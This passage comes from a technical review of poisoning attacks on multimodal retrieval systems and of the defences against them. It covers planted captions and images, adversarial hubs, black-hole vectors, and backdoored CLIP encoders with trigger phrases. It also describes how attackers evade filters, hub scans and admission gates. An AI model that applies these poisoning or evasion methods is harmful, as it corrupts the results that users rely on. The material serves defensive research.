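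Filtering fails more seriously against the global attack. The attack's picture starts as random noise and is irrelevant to every question, so a person would probably reject it immediately. But the attacker moved its embedding towards text in general, which also brought it close to its own caption.

Edemacu and Shokri left the pictures unchanged and compared the similarity scores of true and false captions. The two distributions overlapped heavily for all four retrievers. Their attacker anticipated the check and discarded any false caption that matched its picture too poorly.

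A limit that rejects 5% of genuine pairs would remove about 276 of the 5,521 captions in MusicCaps. Many of these would probably describe a mood or an occasion instead of the sound, and such captions best match a request for study or sleep music.

Checking the image alone worked little better. Ha and colleagues tried feature squeezing, which compares a model's output before and after an image is blurred or reduced to fewer colours. It detected nothing at a strict threshold, and at a looser one it flagged 40% to 51% of planted examples but also 44% to 46% of clean ones. A detector that combined feature squeezing with perplexity found 10.4% of the local attacks made without access to the retriever and 7.2% of those made with it. For global attacks, the rates were 3.2% and 4.0%, lower than the 5% of genuine entries the detector was set to reject.

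In the *Vis-Poison* tests, a detector of edited photographs called TruFor blocked 3.9% of the planted pictures, or 7 out of 180.

Removing perturbations worked much better, but only against attacks that use them. *Poisoned-MRAG* cleaned all 335,135 OVEN pictures with a diffusion model, which reduced the success rate of the clean-label attack by 66 percentage points but that of the attack using copied photographs by only 4. Cleaning took about 23 hours on four large GPUs. It also lowered the share of correct answers when there was no attack from 82% to 70%.

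### Rewording the request

An attacker often writes an entry to match a particular question, so a system can have a language model reword each question before the search. Rewording adds a model call and a short delay to every request. It removes nothing from the database, but a poor rewording can drop a detail the user cared about.

Three of the four papers tested this defence. The table shows percentages before and after rewording. The results for Ha and colleagues are without a reranker, and those for Edemacu and Shokri use BLIP-2 as the generator.

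| Attack | Questions | Planted entries retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoned-MRAG*, clean-label | InfoSeek | 97 → 79 | 94 → 74 |
| *Poisoned-MRAG*, clean-label | OVEN | 95 → 95 | 88 → 87 |
| *Poisoned-MRAG*, copied photograph | InfoSeek | 100 → 100 | 98 → 95 |
| *Poisoned-MRAG*, copied photograph | OVEN | 100 → 100 | 96 → 95 |
| Ha and colleagues, local, no retriever access | MMQA | 36.0 → 40.0 | 22.4 → 24.8 |
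| Ha and colleagues, local, retriever access | MMQA | 88.8 → 85.6 | 56.8 → 51.2 |
| Edemacu and Shokri, CLIP | MMQA | 40.4 → 40.9 | 50.0 → 48.5 |
| Edemacu and Shokri, SigLIP | MMQA | 86.5 → 86.1 | 91.6 → 87.1 |
| Edemacu and Shokri, CLIP | WebQA | 89.1 → 89.3 | 64.5 → 60.3 |
| Edemacu and Shokri, SigLIP | WebQA | 11.4 → 11.4 | 25.4 → 21.1 |

When questions were reworded, only the clean-label attack on InfoSeek lost much of its success. Rewording a question doesn't change the user's photograph, so a copy of that photograph still matches it exactly. The captions by Edemacu and Shokri also remained effective, because rewording a question preserves its meaning and so moves its embedding only a little. Across all 16 of their combinations of retriever, generator and question set, success fell by at most 4.5 percentage points.

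Rewording the questions didn't help against the global attacks either. In these attacks, the attacker's entry lies near questions in general, so its retrieval doesn't depend on the wording of any one question. With LLaVA on MMQA, when the attacker had access only to the retriever, the system answered 8.8% of the original questions correctly and 6.4% of the reworded ones. When the attacker had access to every component, it answered 9.6% of each set correctly.

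### Changing the search or reranking its results

A system that compares pictures and text together can be changed to search only one of them. *Poisoned-MRAG* tested this on 20 InfoSeek questions, so each question accounts for 5 percentage points.

| What the user's query contributes to the search | Clean-label success | Copied-photograph success | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
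| Picture and text together | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Picture only | 60% | 85% | 35% |
| Text only | 75% | 40% | 15% |
| Two separate searches, merged | 65% | 85% | 60% |

Searching by text alone cut the success rate of the copied photographs by more than half, but the system then answered only 15% of questions correctly even when it was not under attack. Running two separate searches preserved more of the correct answers, but most attacks still worked.

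A reranker can also act as a filter, because it compares each result with the request more carefully than the search does. In the system that Ha and colleagues attacked, CLIP retrieves five pairs for each MMQA question. A vision-language model then estimates how likely each pair is to be relevant, and the highest-scoring pair goes to the generator. This adds five model calls per request.

| What the reranker receives | Correct answers without an attack | Success without retriever access | Success with retriever access |
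|---|---|---|---|
| No reranker | 59.2% | 22.4% | 56.8% |
| Pictures | 51.2% | 36.8% | 47.2% |
| Pictures and captions | 56.8% | 40.0% | 48.8% |

These figures use LLaVA as both reranker and generator. Reranking made the attack with retriever access somewhat less successful, presumably because a perturbation that fools CLIP has less effect on a different model. But it made the attack without access much more successful. CLIP alone ranked those planted pairs first for only 36.0% of questions, whereas with a reranker a planted pair only had to reach the top five, and its picture and caption had been made to look relevant to the question. Reranking also placed some wrong genuine pairs above the right ones, which reduced the share of correct answers even without an attack.

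A reranker can't restore an entry the search missed. When Ha and colleagues planted five global entries, they filled nearly all five places in the results, and the system found the true pair for only 1.6% of questions, with or without reranking.

GRADA, a 2025 reranking method for text retrieval, compares the retrieved documents with one another as well as with the query. Tran and colleagues explain that this lowers planted passages in the ranking until they fall below the cutoff. The method needs enough genuine documents among the candidates to make the planted ones stand out.

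### Inspecting the retrieved set

Just before generation, the system has only a few entries to check, so it can use more computation on each. Tran and colleagues describe several recent methods for text. ReliabilityRAG, from 2025, looks for a majority of passages that are consistent with one another. A 2026 method uses the generator's attention to measure each passage's influence and removes passages whose influence is abnormal. RobustRAG generates an answer from each passage separately and combines the answers, which limits the influence of a few planted passages.

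Generating from each passage separately multiplies the computation by the number of passages. Majority methods also discard a correct passage when most of the others repeat the same mistake, and they fail if the attacker supplies most of the passages. These methods suit factual questions, where answers can agree or conflict. It's less clear how a system would combine five pieces of music, or which of them it should treat as wrong.

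Retrieving extra pictures has shown only a small benefit. When Rujin Liang and colleagues retrieved three pictures instead of one, the share of responses giving the attacker's answer fell by at most 11.1 percentage points for any generator, probably because the extra pictures contained little that could correct the false one.

### Three planted entries

None of the researchers tested the filters on the three entries below, so the outcomes are predictions, though earlier measurements support some of them.

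A perplexity filter should catch the unreadable hub text that Deguchi and colleagues found for CLIP, because their search gave no weight to readability. An attacker could restrict the search to readable text, but this would rule out many of the replacements that made the string effective.

An image-text agreement check that used the same CLIP encoder would probably accept the string, because the string outscored human captions on average. An attacker could therefore pair it with almost any everyday photograph, and the check would repeat the error that makes the string a hub. Removing duplicates would reduce a thousand copies to one, but one copy was enough to displace some correct results.

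Suppose an attacker alters a recording of a barking dog so that it matches requests in general, then uploads it with the caption "a dog barking". The caption is natural and true, so text filters have no reason to reject it. An independent encoder used to check that the sound and caption agree should also accept the pair, because the caption describes the sound.

The retrieval encoder might even give the altered pair a higher score than a genuine one. In ImageBind, adversarial hubs matched text requests better on average than genuine images matched their own captions. If the same is true of audio, the altered recording would be close to almost any caption, including its own. The check is more likely to catch a recording altered towards one specific text, because its embedding would move away from the accurate caption.

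A reranker has a better chance because it compares the recording with the request. If a request for "soothing jazz tunes" returns a recording of a barking dog, either an unrelated encoder or a simple comparison with the caption should reveal the mismatch. Transfer tests by Zhang, Suya and colleagues support using an unrelated encoder, because hubs transferred between the closely related ImageBind and OpenCLIP ViT but almost never to the other two encoders.

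A fluent music caption that opens with "steady tones for sleep" and then describes a dark drone is the hardest of the three to filter. Because a language model wrote it, another language model will probably assign it low perplexity, perhaps lower than that of many genuine captions. It contains no instructions to the generator, and a web search can't disprove a description of long low notes.

An agreement check could catch the caption if the attacker attached an unrelated recording. But the attacker could upload a real drone recording, or use a music generator to make one from the caption. The caption would then describe the sound accurately, so even a perfect check would accept it. The harm comes from giving this music to someone who wants to sleep, and the check doesn't take the request into account.

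If the operator used CLAP for the check, the attacker could also perturb an unrelated recording until CLAP matched it to the caption. Checking with a separate model would make that harder but wouldn't help when the recording really is a drone.

Rewording the request would remove phrases the attacker had copied from it but keep its purpose. It could even help the attack. If a language model turned a request for sleep music into "slow, sustained, low and sparse", the new wording would fit the attacker's drone as well as it fit a lullaby.

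Majority methods could also help the attacker. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, planted captions took most of the top five places, so a filter that removed outliers would tend to remove the genuine captions. Retrieving at most one caption per contributor would prevent this if the attacker had a single account, but would not stop an attacker with five.

The system could instead have a language model, or the user, check whether each retrieved caption suits the request's purpose. Ding and colleagues' participants could have made a similar check when they chose which retrieved terms to keep. A strict check might reject captions that mention rumbling or detuned layers, but it would also reject captions for some genuine ambient music that people use to fall asleep.

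## What can checks on the embeddings catch?

The filters described so far check an entry's source or content. An operator can also check which searches return it. If one recording comes up for requests about jazz, thunder and birdsong, something is probably wrong with its embedding, whatever the recording sounds like.

To find such entries, the operator runs a set of sample queries, called probes, and counts how often each entry reaches the top *k*. With *M* probes and *N* entries, the average count is *Mk*/*N*, so 10,000 probes with *k* = 20 in a database of 5,000 entries give an average of 40. An adversarial hub may appear thousands of times. The operator can lower the scores of such entries, send them for review, or refuse them at upload.

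The probes limit what any of these checks can find. An entry that dominates requests for sleep music gets a low count if none of the probes mention sleep. Probes made from stored images would also probably miss an image hub aimed at typed requests, because of the modality gap.

### Lowering the scores of hubs

Bogolin and colleagues introduced querybank normalisation in 2022 to reduce natural hubs in searches across media. Zhang and colleagues tested it against the hubs they had made by altering images. The method keeps a bank of typical queries and penalises entries that match many of them:

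$$\eta_q(j)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\exp(\beta s_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(\beta p_{j,i})} & \text{if the top-ranked entry for } q \text{ is in } \mathcal{A}\\[2ex] s_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *s*ⱼ is the cosine between the request *q* and entry *j*, and the *p* values are the cosines between entry *j* and the *K* bank queries closest to it. A higher β makes the correction stronger. The set 𝒜 contains every entry that appears in the top results for at least one bank query. If the top-ranked entry for a request isn't in 𝒜, the scores stay as they are.

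Suppose β is 20 and the bank has three queries. A hub has a cosine of 0.40 with the request and 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41 with the bank queries. The correct image has a cosine of 0.31 with the request and 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02 with the bank queries. After normalisation, the hub scores 0.33 and the correct image scores 1.21, so the correct image now ranks above the hub.

The method worked well against hubs aimed at all requests, but not against hubs aimed at one subject. The results below are for ImageBind and MSCOCO captions, without and with normalisation.

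| Target of the hub | Targeted captions: hub first | Targeted captions: hub in top ten | Unrelated captions: hub first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 85.1% → 0.0% | 99.0% → 12.2% | Not applicable |
| One word | 28.6% → 22.9% | 61.7% → 53.6% | 0.2% → 0.0% |
| One cluster | 100% → 95.3% | 100% → 99.0% | 8.6% → 0.1% |

With a universal hub in the database, normalisation raised the share of captions whose top result was the correct image from 10.9% to 49.7%. It also raised that share slightly on a clean database, from 48.4% to 49.9%.

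A system that gives its generator several entries is less protected than the fall to 0% suggests, because the universal hub still reached the top ten for about one caption in eight. This may be because the correction changes a caption's scores only if its top-ranked image is in 𝒜. Before normalisation, the hub was in the top five but not first for 13% of captions, and it keeps its place for any of these whose top-ranked image isn't in 𝒜.

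A hub for one subject survives normalisation because a bank of typical queries contains few about that subject. Normalisation even made the cluster hubs harder to notice. Before it, a typical cluster hub ranked first for about 2,150 unrelated captions. Afterwards, it ranked first for only about 25, but still for nearly all of its targets.

Keeping the method up to date also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues write that the operator must recompute the set 𝒜 and the comparisons with the bank after every upload, and that the bank might need millions of queries. An operator who recomputes them only periodically leaves each new hub unchecked until the next update. Zhang and colleagues tested the version that recomputes after every upload, although they consider it impractical for a large system.

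A variant that uses only the bank queries nearest to the stored entries runs over 100 times faster. With this variant, the universal hubs ranked first for 3.3% of captions and in the top ten for 45.2%. The attacker had not adapted the hubs to either version.

### Adding a second bank

Wang, Jian and Xue (2023), in *Balance Act*, compare each entry with a bank of typical database items as well as a bank of queries. They argue that a natural hub is close to items in both media. Their dual-bank normalisation multiplies two corrected scores:

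$$\hat s_{q,j}=\frac{\exp(\beta_1 s_j)}{\sum_{i}\exp(\beta_1 a_{j,i})}\times\frac{\exp(\beta_2 s_j)}{\sum_{i}\exp(\beta_2 b_{j,i})}$$

The *a* values are entry *j*'s similarities to the banked items, and the *b* values are its similarities to the banked queries. A second version applies each correction only when the top-ranked entry is a suspected hub, because a bank that represents the data poorly can make results worse.

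The method improved ordinary searches a little. On MSR-VTT, a collection of captioned videos, the older search model CE+ ranked the correct video first for 12.6% of captions. The share rose to 13.3% with a query bank and 14.9% with both banks. For the stronger X-CLIP, it rose from 46.3% to 48.6% with a query bank and 48.8% with both.

Wang and colleagues did not test the method against an attack, and the second bank might help an attacker. An altered image that has moved towards the text requests may be less similar to the stored images than they are to one another. Its sum over the banked items would then be small, which would raise its score. This problem would be less serious in a search that compares requests with captions, since both are text.

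### Scanning the whole database

An operator can also look for hubs and remove them instead of changing the ranking. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes HubScan, a scanner that Cisco released as open-source software in February 2026. It probes the database, gives every entry a combined score from several detectors, and lists the highest-scoring entries for review.

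The main detector counts appearances in the top *k*, with more weight for high ranks and close matches. It converts each count to a robust z-score, which measures how far the count *x* is from the median in units of typical variation:

$$z=\frac{x-\text{median}}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the counts and their median. The constant 1.4826 makes the result comparable with an ordinary z-score when the data follow a normal distribution.

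For example, nine entries might have counts of 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 60. The median is 4 and the MAD is 2, so the last entry has a MAD-based z-score of 56 / (1.4826 × 2), or about 18.9. Its ordinary z-score would be only 2.8, because the 60 inflates both the mean (10.1) and the standard deviation (17.7), which makes the hub harder to detect.

HubScan also groups the probes into clusters and calculates how evenly an entry's appearances are spread across them:

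$$S=-\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c\log p_c$$

*C* is the number of clusters and *p*_c is the share of the entry's appearances that come from cluster *c*. *S* is 0 if all the appearances come from one cluster and 1 if every cluster contributes equally. Universal hubs averaged 0.92 and single-subject hubs averaged 0.06, so this detector helps only against universal hubs.

Another detector adds random noise to the probes and checks whether an entry still appears in the results. A central hub should still appear, so HubScan treats stability as suspicious. In a test, results for hubs built by optimisation changed by less than 4%, while those for hubs built by averaging documents changed by up to 68%. Habler and colleagues conclude that the detector catches the averaged hubs, but its formula would give them a low score. The test also used far more noise than the default setting. In a 512-number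 embedding, the noise would be over three times as long as the original probe, so the changed probes would have little in common with the originals.

A domain scan repeats the count using only the probes on one subject. For databases with several media, HubScan also counts how often an entry appears for queries in a different medium. This count may reveal an unusual entry in a mixed database, but it adds nothing when every query is text and every entry is a recording.

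### How many alerts does a scan produce?

Habler and colleagues planted ten universal hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 images, one of food pictures and one of MSCOCO photographs. They set an alert budget, the share of entries an operator is willing to review. The results were the same for both collections.

| Alert budget | Alerts in the test | Hubs found | Alerts per million entries |
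|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 2,000 |
| 0.4% | 20 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 4,000 |

At the higher budget, half of the alerts in the test were false. If a database of a million entries also contained ten hubs, at least 3,990 of the 4,000 alerts would be false.

The operator could set a minimum score instead. When Habler and colleagues scanned a million ordinary web passages from the MS MARCO collection, all scores were below 10, while the planted hubs in the smaller tests had scored 13 to 17. A minimum of 10 would have flagged those hubs without any false alerts on the web passages.

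However, the hubs and the web passages were not in the same database. A z-score depends on the other entries, so a hub might score differently among a million passages. If the scan of the million passages used 10,000 probes and *k* = 20, as the smaller scans did, there were only 200,000 places to fill, so at least 80% of the passages would have had a count of 0. The median and the MAD would then both be 0. The z-score formula divides by the MAD, so the scan would have needed a substitute, and the scores would depend on which one it used.

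The hubs were also easier to build than real ones because Habler and colleagues optimised the hubs' embeddings directly, without having to find an image that produced them. A hub made from a real image or recording would probably be less central and have a lower count.

The scan becomes less reliable when the attacker plants many entries, because those entries change what looks normal. Habler and colleagues measure reliability as the chance that a planted entry scores above an ordinary one. That chance was 100% on all five test collections when planted entries made up at most 2% of the database. When they made up 10%, it averaged 92% and fell to 76% on a collection of computer code.

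### Checking an entry before it goes in

A periodic scan leaves a new hub in place until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, published in June, propose an admission gate that tests each entry at upload. The gate compares the new entry *d* with a fixed set of *M* probes, which they call sentinels:

$$h(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[d\cdot q_j>\tau_j\big]$$

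Here *d* and *q*ⱼ are the embeddings of the new entry and of sentinel *j*, and τⱼ is that sentinel's *k*-th highest score among entries already in the database. The bracket is 1 if the new entry would enter the top *k* and 0 otherwise, so *h* is the share of sentinels whose results the entry would change. If *h* is above a set limit, the entry goes into quarantine.

The tests used a text encoder, 5,571 sentinels and 100,000 documents on finance, medicine and science. Pathak and Sharma set the limit so that it would quarantine 1% of a sample of ordinary documents. That limit was 0.0007 of the sentinels, so they quarantined any document that would enter the top ten for more than about four of them.

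The gate stopped every universal hub and, at the main test setting, every single-subject hub. It also quarantined 1.2% of random documents. It quarantined 86% of natural hubs, the 1% of documents that already appeared most often in searches. This suggests that natural hubs made up roughly seven in ten of the false alarms among random documents. Losing these hubs could affect many searches.

The gate takes much less computation than repeated scans. For each sentinel, it keeps a list of the 50 highest scores in the database. A new document changes the list only if it scores higher than one already there, and after a deletion the next score moves up. Scoring a document and updating the lists took 0.9 of the 29.3 milliseconds needed to add it.

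This suggests that querybank normalisation could take less compute too. Comparing an entry with the query bank doesn't depend on the other entries, so an upload needs new comparisons only for the uploaded entry. The operator would still have to update 𝒜, but storing the best scores, as the gate does, could make that fairly quick.

A later test used hubs made of real words that didn't form readable text. The gate stopped 91% of them on average over five runs, and 79% in the worst run. Its success also depended on the encoder. With e5-large, it stopped only 58% of the hubs for one subject.

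### Do separate checks for each subject help?

A hub that dominates one subject might have a modest count overall, so checking each subject separately seems sensible. Habler and colleagues found that this helped, but Pathak and Sharma found no reliable benefit.

Habler and colleagues planted ten harmful hubs for particular subjects alongside 15 harmless universal hubs. They allowed ten alerts. In the overall scan, all ten alerts flagged harmless hubs, so the harmful ones were missed. When they scanned only the target subject, they found all ten harmful hubs.

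Pathak and Sharma gave each document a z-score for each of 500 subjects and used the highest. In their main tests, this never caught more hubs than the overall count did. Over five repeated runs with computed embeddings, the largest gain at any setting averaged 1.8 percentage points, and three of the runs showed no gain. With hubs made of real words, the separate scores caught 85% on average, compared with 91% for the overall count.

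The alert limits explain most of the disagreement. In the HubScan test, a harmful hub outscored an ordinary entry 99.5% of the time, even in the overall scan. On average, then, about 25 of the 5,000 entries scored higher than a harmful hub, so a few dozen alerts would probably have revealed most of the harmful hubs. The gate has no fixed number of alerts and quarantines everything above its limit, so harmless hubs can't crowd out harmful ones.

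Pathak and Sharma also ran HubScan on their own documents and hubs. With a budget of 0.4%, or about 400 alerts, the overall scan found every hub, so the subject scans could not improve on it. They had 24 universal hubs and 40 for single subjects, which allowed several alerts per hub, compared with one per harmful hub in the original test.

The original test also scanned the subject that the attacker had targeted, which an operator wouldn't know. An operator would have to scan every subject. With the 40 subjects in the MSCOCO test and ten alerts for each, this could produce up to 400 alerts for about 5,000 images. The 15 harmless hubs were also unusual, because natural hubs are much weaker than optimised ones. However, an attacker could plant harmless hubs to use up the alerts.

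The attacks may explain part of the difference. Pathak and Sharma varied how strongly their hubs avoided other subjects. A higher setting in the table means the attacker gave more weight to avoiding those subjects.

| Setting | Queries on the target subject that retrieve the hub | All sentinels that retrieve it | Hubs caught by the overall gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 21.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 6.6% | 100% |
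| 4 | 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 7% | 0.0% | 35.5% |

By the time the gate missed most of the hubs, those hubs reached few people even within the target subject. Pathak and Sharma link this to the geometry of text encoders, where the centroid of each subject usually points in much the same direction as the centroid of all queries. Moving a hub towards one therefore also moves it towards the other. The hubs in the HubScan test may have been more concentrated on their subjects, but the two papers measure concentration differently, so the attacks can't be compared directly.

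In at least one case, the result depended on the data. COVID-19 research was a narrow subject with only 50 queries, and an effective hub could pass both the overall gate and the separate checks. The separate checks did worse because genuine documents on the subject were also tightly grouped. The overall count can therefore miss a hub in an isolated subject, and checking that subject separately may miss it too.

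### Vectors planted at the centre of each cluster

The checks so far apply to entries whose embeddings the operator computes. In the black-hole attack, studied by Li and colleagues, the attacker supplies the vectors directly. The attacker divides the embeddings into clusters and plants vectors close to each cluster's centroid, where there are almost no genuine ones. When the whole database was treated as one cluster, planted vectors appeared in the top ten for about 30% of queries. With more than 3,000 clusters, they appeared for 93% of queries on HotpotQA and filled 77% of all top-ten places.

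They also worsened the answers of a question-answering system that used the database. Its F1 score, which measures how closely answers match the correct ones, fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA. Reranking more candidates did little to stop the attack.

Li and colleagues tested three ways of transforming embeddings to reduce hubs. Z-score normalisation rescales the numbers. Centred normalisation subtracts the average embedding from every vector, then scales the results to length 1. The third, noHub, computes new embeddings designed to contain fewer hubs. The first three columns of results give the share of top-ten places that planted vectors filled.

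| Method | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | Genuine results kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 54.9% | 52.9% | 100% |
| Z-score normalisation | 83.1% | 65.4% | 68.7% | 86–90% |
| Centred normalisation | 1.7% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 59–77% |
| noHub | 0.7% | 13.9% | 47.3% | 5–11% |

The last column apparently measures searches without planted vectors, because genuine results couldn't otherwise fill 86% of the places while planted vectors filled 83%. Z-score normalisation made the attack stronger on all three collections, although Li and colleagues describe it as failing to suppress the attack. Centred normalisation stopped most of the attack but changed roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the genuine results. The noHub method made the search almost useless.

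They also tested a simple scan, using 0.1% of the vectors in each cluster as probes (at least one per cluster). They counted how often each stored vector appeared in the search results and removed any whose count was more than twice the median. They calculated the median only from vectors that appeared at least once, so that the many zero counts wouldn't skew it. With a fast index, the probe searches took seconds.

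The scan's success depended on how the attacker chose the clusters. The table shows the share of top-ten results that were planted vectors before and after the scan.

| Collection | Attacker clustered the database's own embeddings | Attacker clustered public questions |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% → 7.1% | 93.4% → 91.9% |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% → 1.5% | 39.0% → 17.4% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% → 1.6% | 81.5% → 68.1% |

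The scan kept about 95% of the genuine results, but it largely failed when the attacker used public questions. Those planted vectors lay near questions, while the probes came from the stored documents. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in SeCon-RAG, which removes vectors close to a cluster's centre. It flagged 98.3% of the planted vectors when the attacker used the database's own embeddings, but only 13.5% when the attacker used public questions.

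These tests used text, but the problem could be worse for music, because probes made from captions that describe sound would poorly represent requests that describe a purpose. An operator should use real requests as probes when they are available, and HubScan can include them.

An operator who accepts ready-made vectors can check them more directly by embedding the attached text again and comparing the results, because a black-hole vector doesn't come from its text. Li and colleagues note that re-embedding every entry with a new model would remove the planted vectors, but they consider this too expensive to do often. Checking a random sample with the original encoder would take much less computation. If 1% of the vectors were planted, a sample of 500 would have about a 99.3% chance of including at least one, which wouldn't match the newly computed vector. This check wouldn't catch a planted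 caption or an altered recording, because its embedding does come from its content.

### Would a caption for sleep music look like a hub?

A caption planted to match one request about sleep is unlikely to be retrieved for requests about jazz or traffic noise. HubScan's spread detector would give it a low score because most of its retrievals would come from one cluster of requests. The total number of times it would be retrieved is harder to predict.

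Suppose an operator runs 10,000 real requests through MusicCaps after the attack and retrieves five captions for each. The average caption would appear about nine times. If 1% of the requests concern sleep and the system retrieves a planted caption for all of them, that caption would appear 100 times, which might be enough to trigger an alert.

But a genuine caption can have a high count for the same reason if it is useful for a common request. Before the attack, genuine captions filled all 500 places for those sleep requests. If only a few captions in the database mention sleep, those few would have appeared repeatedly. The planted captions would then take their places and end up with similar counts.

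The admission gate would have the same problem. A limit of four sentinels would be far too strict for MusicCaps, because with 5,571 sentinels and five results each, the average caption would appear five times. The operator would have to raise the limit until the gate quarantined only the most popular captions. These might include a planted sleep caption, but they would also include the best genuine ones. In the tests on text, the gate similarly quarantined most natural hubs.

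An attacker can also stay below a limit by writing captions that match fewer requests, as happened with Pathak and Sharma's hubs when they were kept away from other subjects. Hubs with lower counts were also less successful within the target subject, so a check could at least limit the damage. The same may apply to captions, since one that works for every wording of a sleep request would be easier to notice than one that repeats a single user's words. Pathak and Sharma exclude attacks on single queries from their threat model, and Habler and colleagues acknowledge that attacks that appear rarely may escape their scan.

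A caption aimed at one kind of request would therefore probably look like a popular caption or an ordinary one. These checks are better suited to catching an altered recording that matches requests in general, provided the probes are typed requests. For sleep captions, they could at most produce a list of popular entries for someone to read.

Pathak and Sharma's design also includes a monitor for many new entries that arrive in the same region of the space while each stays below the limit. Five captions about sleep from one day's uploads might trigger it, but so might a record label adding its catalogue of sleep music. An attacker could also try to avoid detection by spreading the uploads over several months.

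## Does the way an encoder is trained make it easier or harder to fool?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker searches for an input that a finished encoder places badly. An attacker who can add material to the training data can instead change where the encoder places ordinary inputs. Developers can also defend an encoder by training it to ignore small alterations or by discouraging hubs during training. The experiments below used encoders for text, images and video, but none used CLAP.

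### How mismatched pairs teach a false association

Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of paired images and texts together, whether or not they match. If an attacker pairs a photograph of an aeroplane with the caption "a lamb on the grass", training adjusts both encoders to bring the two closer.

The pull is strongest on the pairs that fit worst. For one direction of the contrastive loss, the rate at which a pair's loss ℓ falls as its cosine *s* rises is:

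$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}=\frac{1-p}{\tau}$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives the supplied partner, and τ is the temperature. In the earlier example, a recording had a cosine of 0.5 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with two others. At a temperature of 0.1, *p* was 0.94, so the pull was about 0.6. If an attacker supplied the caption with a cosine of 0.1 as the partner instead, *p* would be 0.02 and the pull about 9.8, roughly 15 times as strong. A single false pair still has little effect among millions, but many pairs with the same mismatch pull in the same direction.

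Yang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, tested this on image search. They trained a released CLIP model further on captioned photographs, including 125 false pairs (0.08% of the training data) that each matched a caption about sheep with the same photograph of an aeroplane. When they searched with other captions about sheep, the aeroplane came first for 32.0% of them and was in the top five for 92.8%, compared with 3.2% for randomly chosen captions.

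In ordinary searches, the encoder ranked the correct image in the top ten for 97.3% of captions, compared with 97.1% for a model trained on clean data. An operator who ran only a standard test would therefore have no reason to suspect the encoder.

A backdoor makes the false association depend on a trigger, such as a rare word or a fixed phrase. The attacker adds the same trigger to many unrelated captions and pairs each one with a picture of a boat. Since the captions have nothing else in common, the encoder learns to link the trigger with boats. Requests without the trigger still return the right pictures.

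### Choosing the false captions

The captions in the 2023 experiment came from existing data. This limits an attacker because many subjects have too few captions, and a caption often mentions surroundings that have little to do with its subject. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to select better captions and write more of them.

Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a dog to match text about boats. The program collects captions about boats and tries removing a few words from each in every possible combination. It treats one of the shortened versions as the caption's background:

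$$b^*=\arg\max_{b}\big(\cos(b,x)-\cos(b,z)\big)$$

In this formula, *b* is the embedding of a shortened caption, *x* is the embedding of the caption's picture, and *z* is the centroid of phrases such as "a photo of a boat". The chosen version describes the picture well without naming the subject. The program then ranks the full captions by how close their backgrounds are to *z*. "A boat moored in the harbour" would rank high because "moored in the harbour" still suggests boats, while "A boat on my kitchen table" would rank low.

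To write more captions, the program adds part of the picture's embedding to the caption's embedding and has a decoder turn the result into new sentences. The program keeps the sentences that share the fewest words with those already chosen.

Yao and colleagues trained small CLIP models from scratch on a million image-text pairs from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. For the poisoning test, they chose 24 photographs, gave each a random wrong subject, and planted 35 false captions per photograph, for a total of 840 pairs, or about 0.08% of the data. The trained model assigned 23 of the 24 photographs to the attacker's subject, a reported success rate of 95.83%. With the method of Ziqing Yang and colleagues, it did so for 15.

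This figure measures classification, so it doesn't show how often a search would return the photographs. It also covers only pictures that were in the training data with false captions. An attacker targeting a retrieval system this way would also have to get the same picture into the knowledge base.

Yao and colleagues tested their backdoor on image retrieval, using 50 pictures of boats and the trigger "Please return high-quality results." They added this sentence to captions from MSCOCO and searched for images. A picture of a boat came first for 98.68% of the captions, compared with 0.38% when the model had no backdoor. With the rare word "zx" as the trigger and only 100 planted pairs, the figure was 92.66%.

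The sentence may be the more dangerous trigger. Someone has to put "zx" into a request deliberately, but a user might ask for high-quality results on their own, and an application might add such a phrase to every request.

Choosing the captions carefully matters less for a system that retrieves several images. When Yao and colleagues added the trigger sentence to random captions rather than optimised ones, a boat image ranked first for 64.41% of requests and in the top ten for 96.05%. Optimised captions raised the top-ten figure to 100%.

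The models in these tests were much weaker than the encoders people download. The clean version was trained on a million pairs, compared with CLIP's 400 million, and classified only 33.4% of test images correctly. The same 840 pairs would make up about 0.0002% of CLIP's training data, and the experiments don't show whether that would be enough.

### Defences against poisoned training data

An operator who tried to remove false pairs before training would have to find almost all of them. *Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) cites an earlier attack that succeeded with as few as 3 planted samples among 3 million. Perplexity filtering would be a poor choice because the captions from ToxicTextCLIP had an average perplexity of 409, compared with 755 for the original web captions.

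Semantic Shield leaves the false pairs in the data and tries to stop the encoder from learning from them. Before training, a language model lists the visible details each caption implies, such as a paw, fur and green grass for a caption about a dog in a park. During training, the image encoder learns to match patches of the picture to these details, and an extra loss penalises it for giving weight to patches that match none of them. If an attacker has pasted a coloured square onto pictures as a trigger, the square matches nothing in the list, so it should have little influence on the embedding. The method also gives less weight to a whole pair when its picture and its list of details match poorly.

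Ishmam and Thomas report that Semantic Shield did better than CleanCLIP, an earlier defence, in every setting they tested. Its control over attention to image patches can't act on a trigger in the text, as in ToxicTextCLIP. Its weighting of whole image-caption pairs might still help, since a picture of a boat would match few of the details implied by a caption about a dog.

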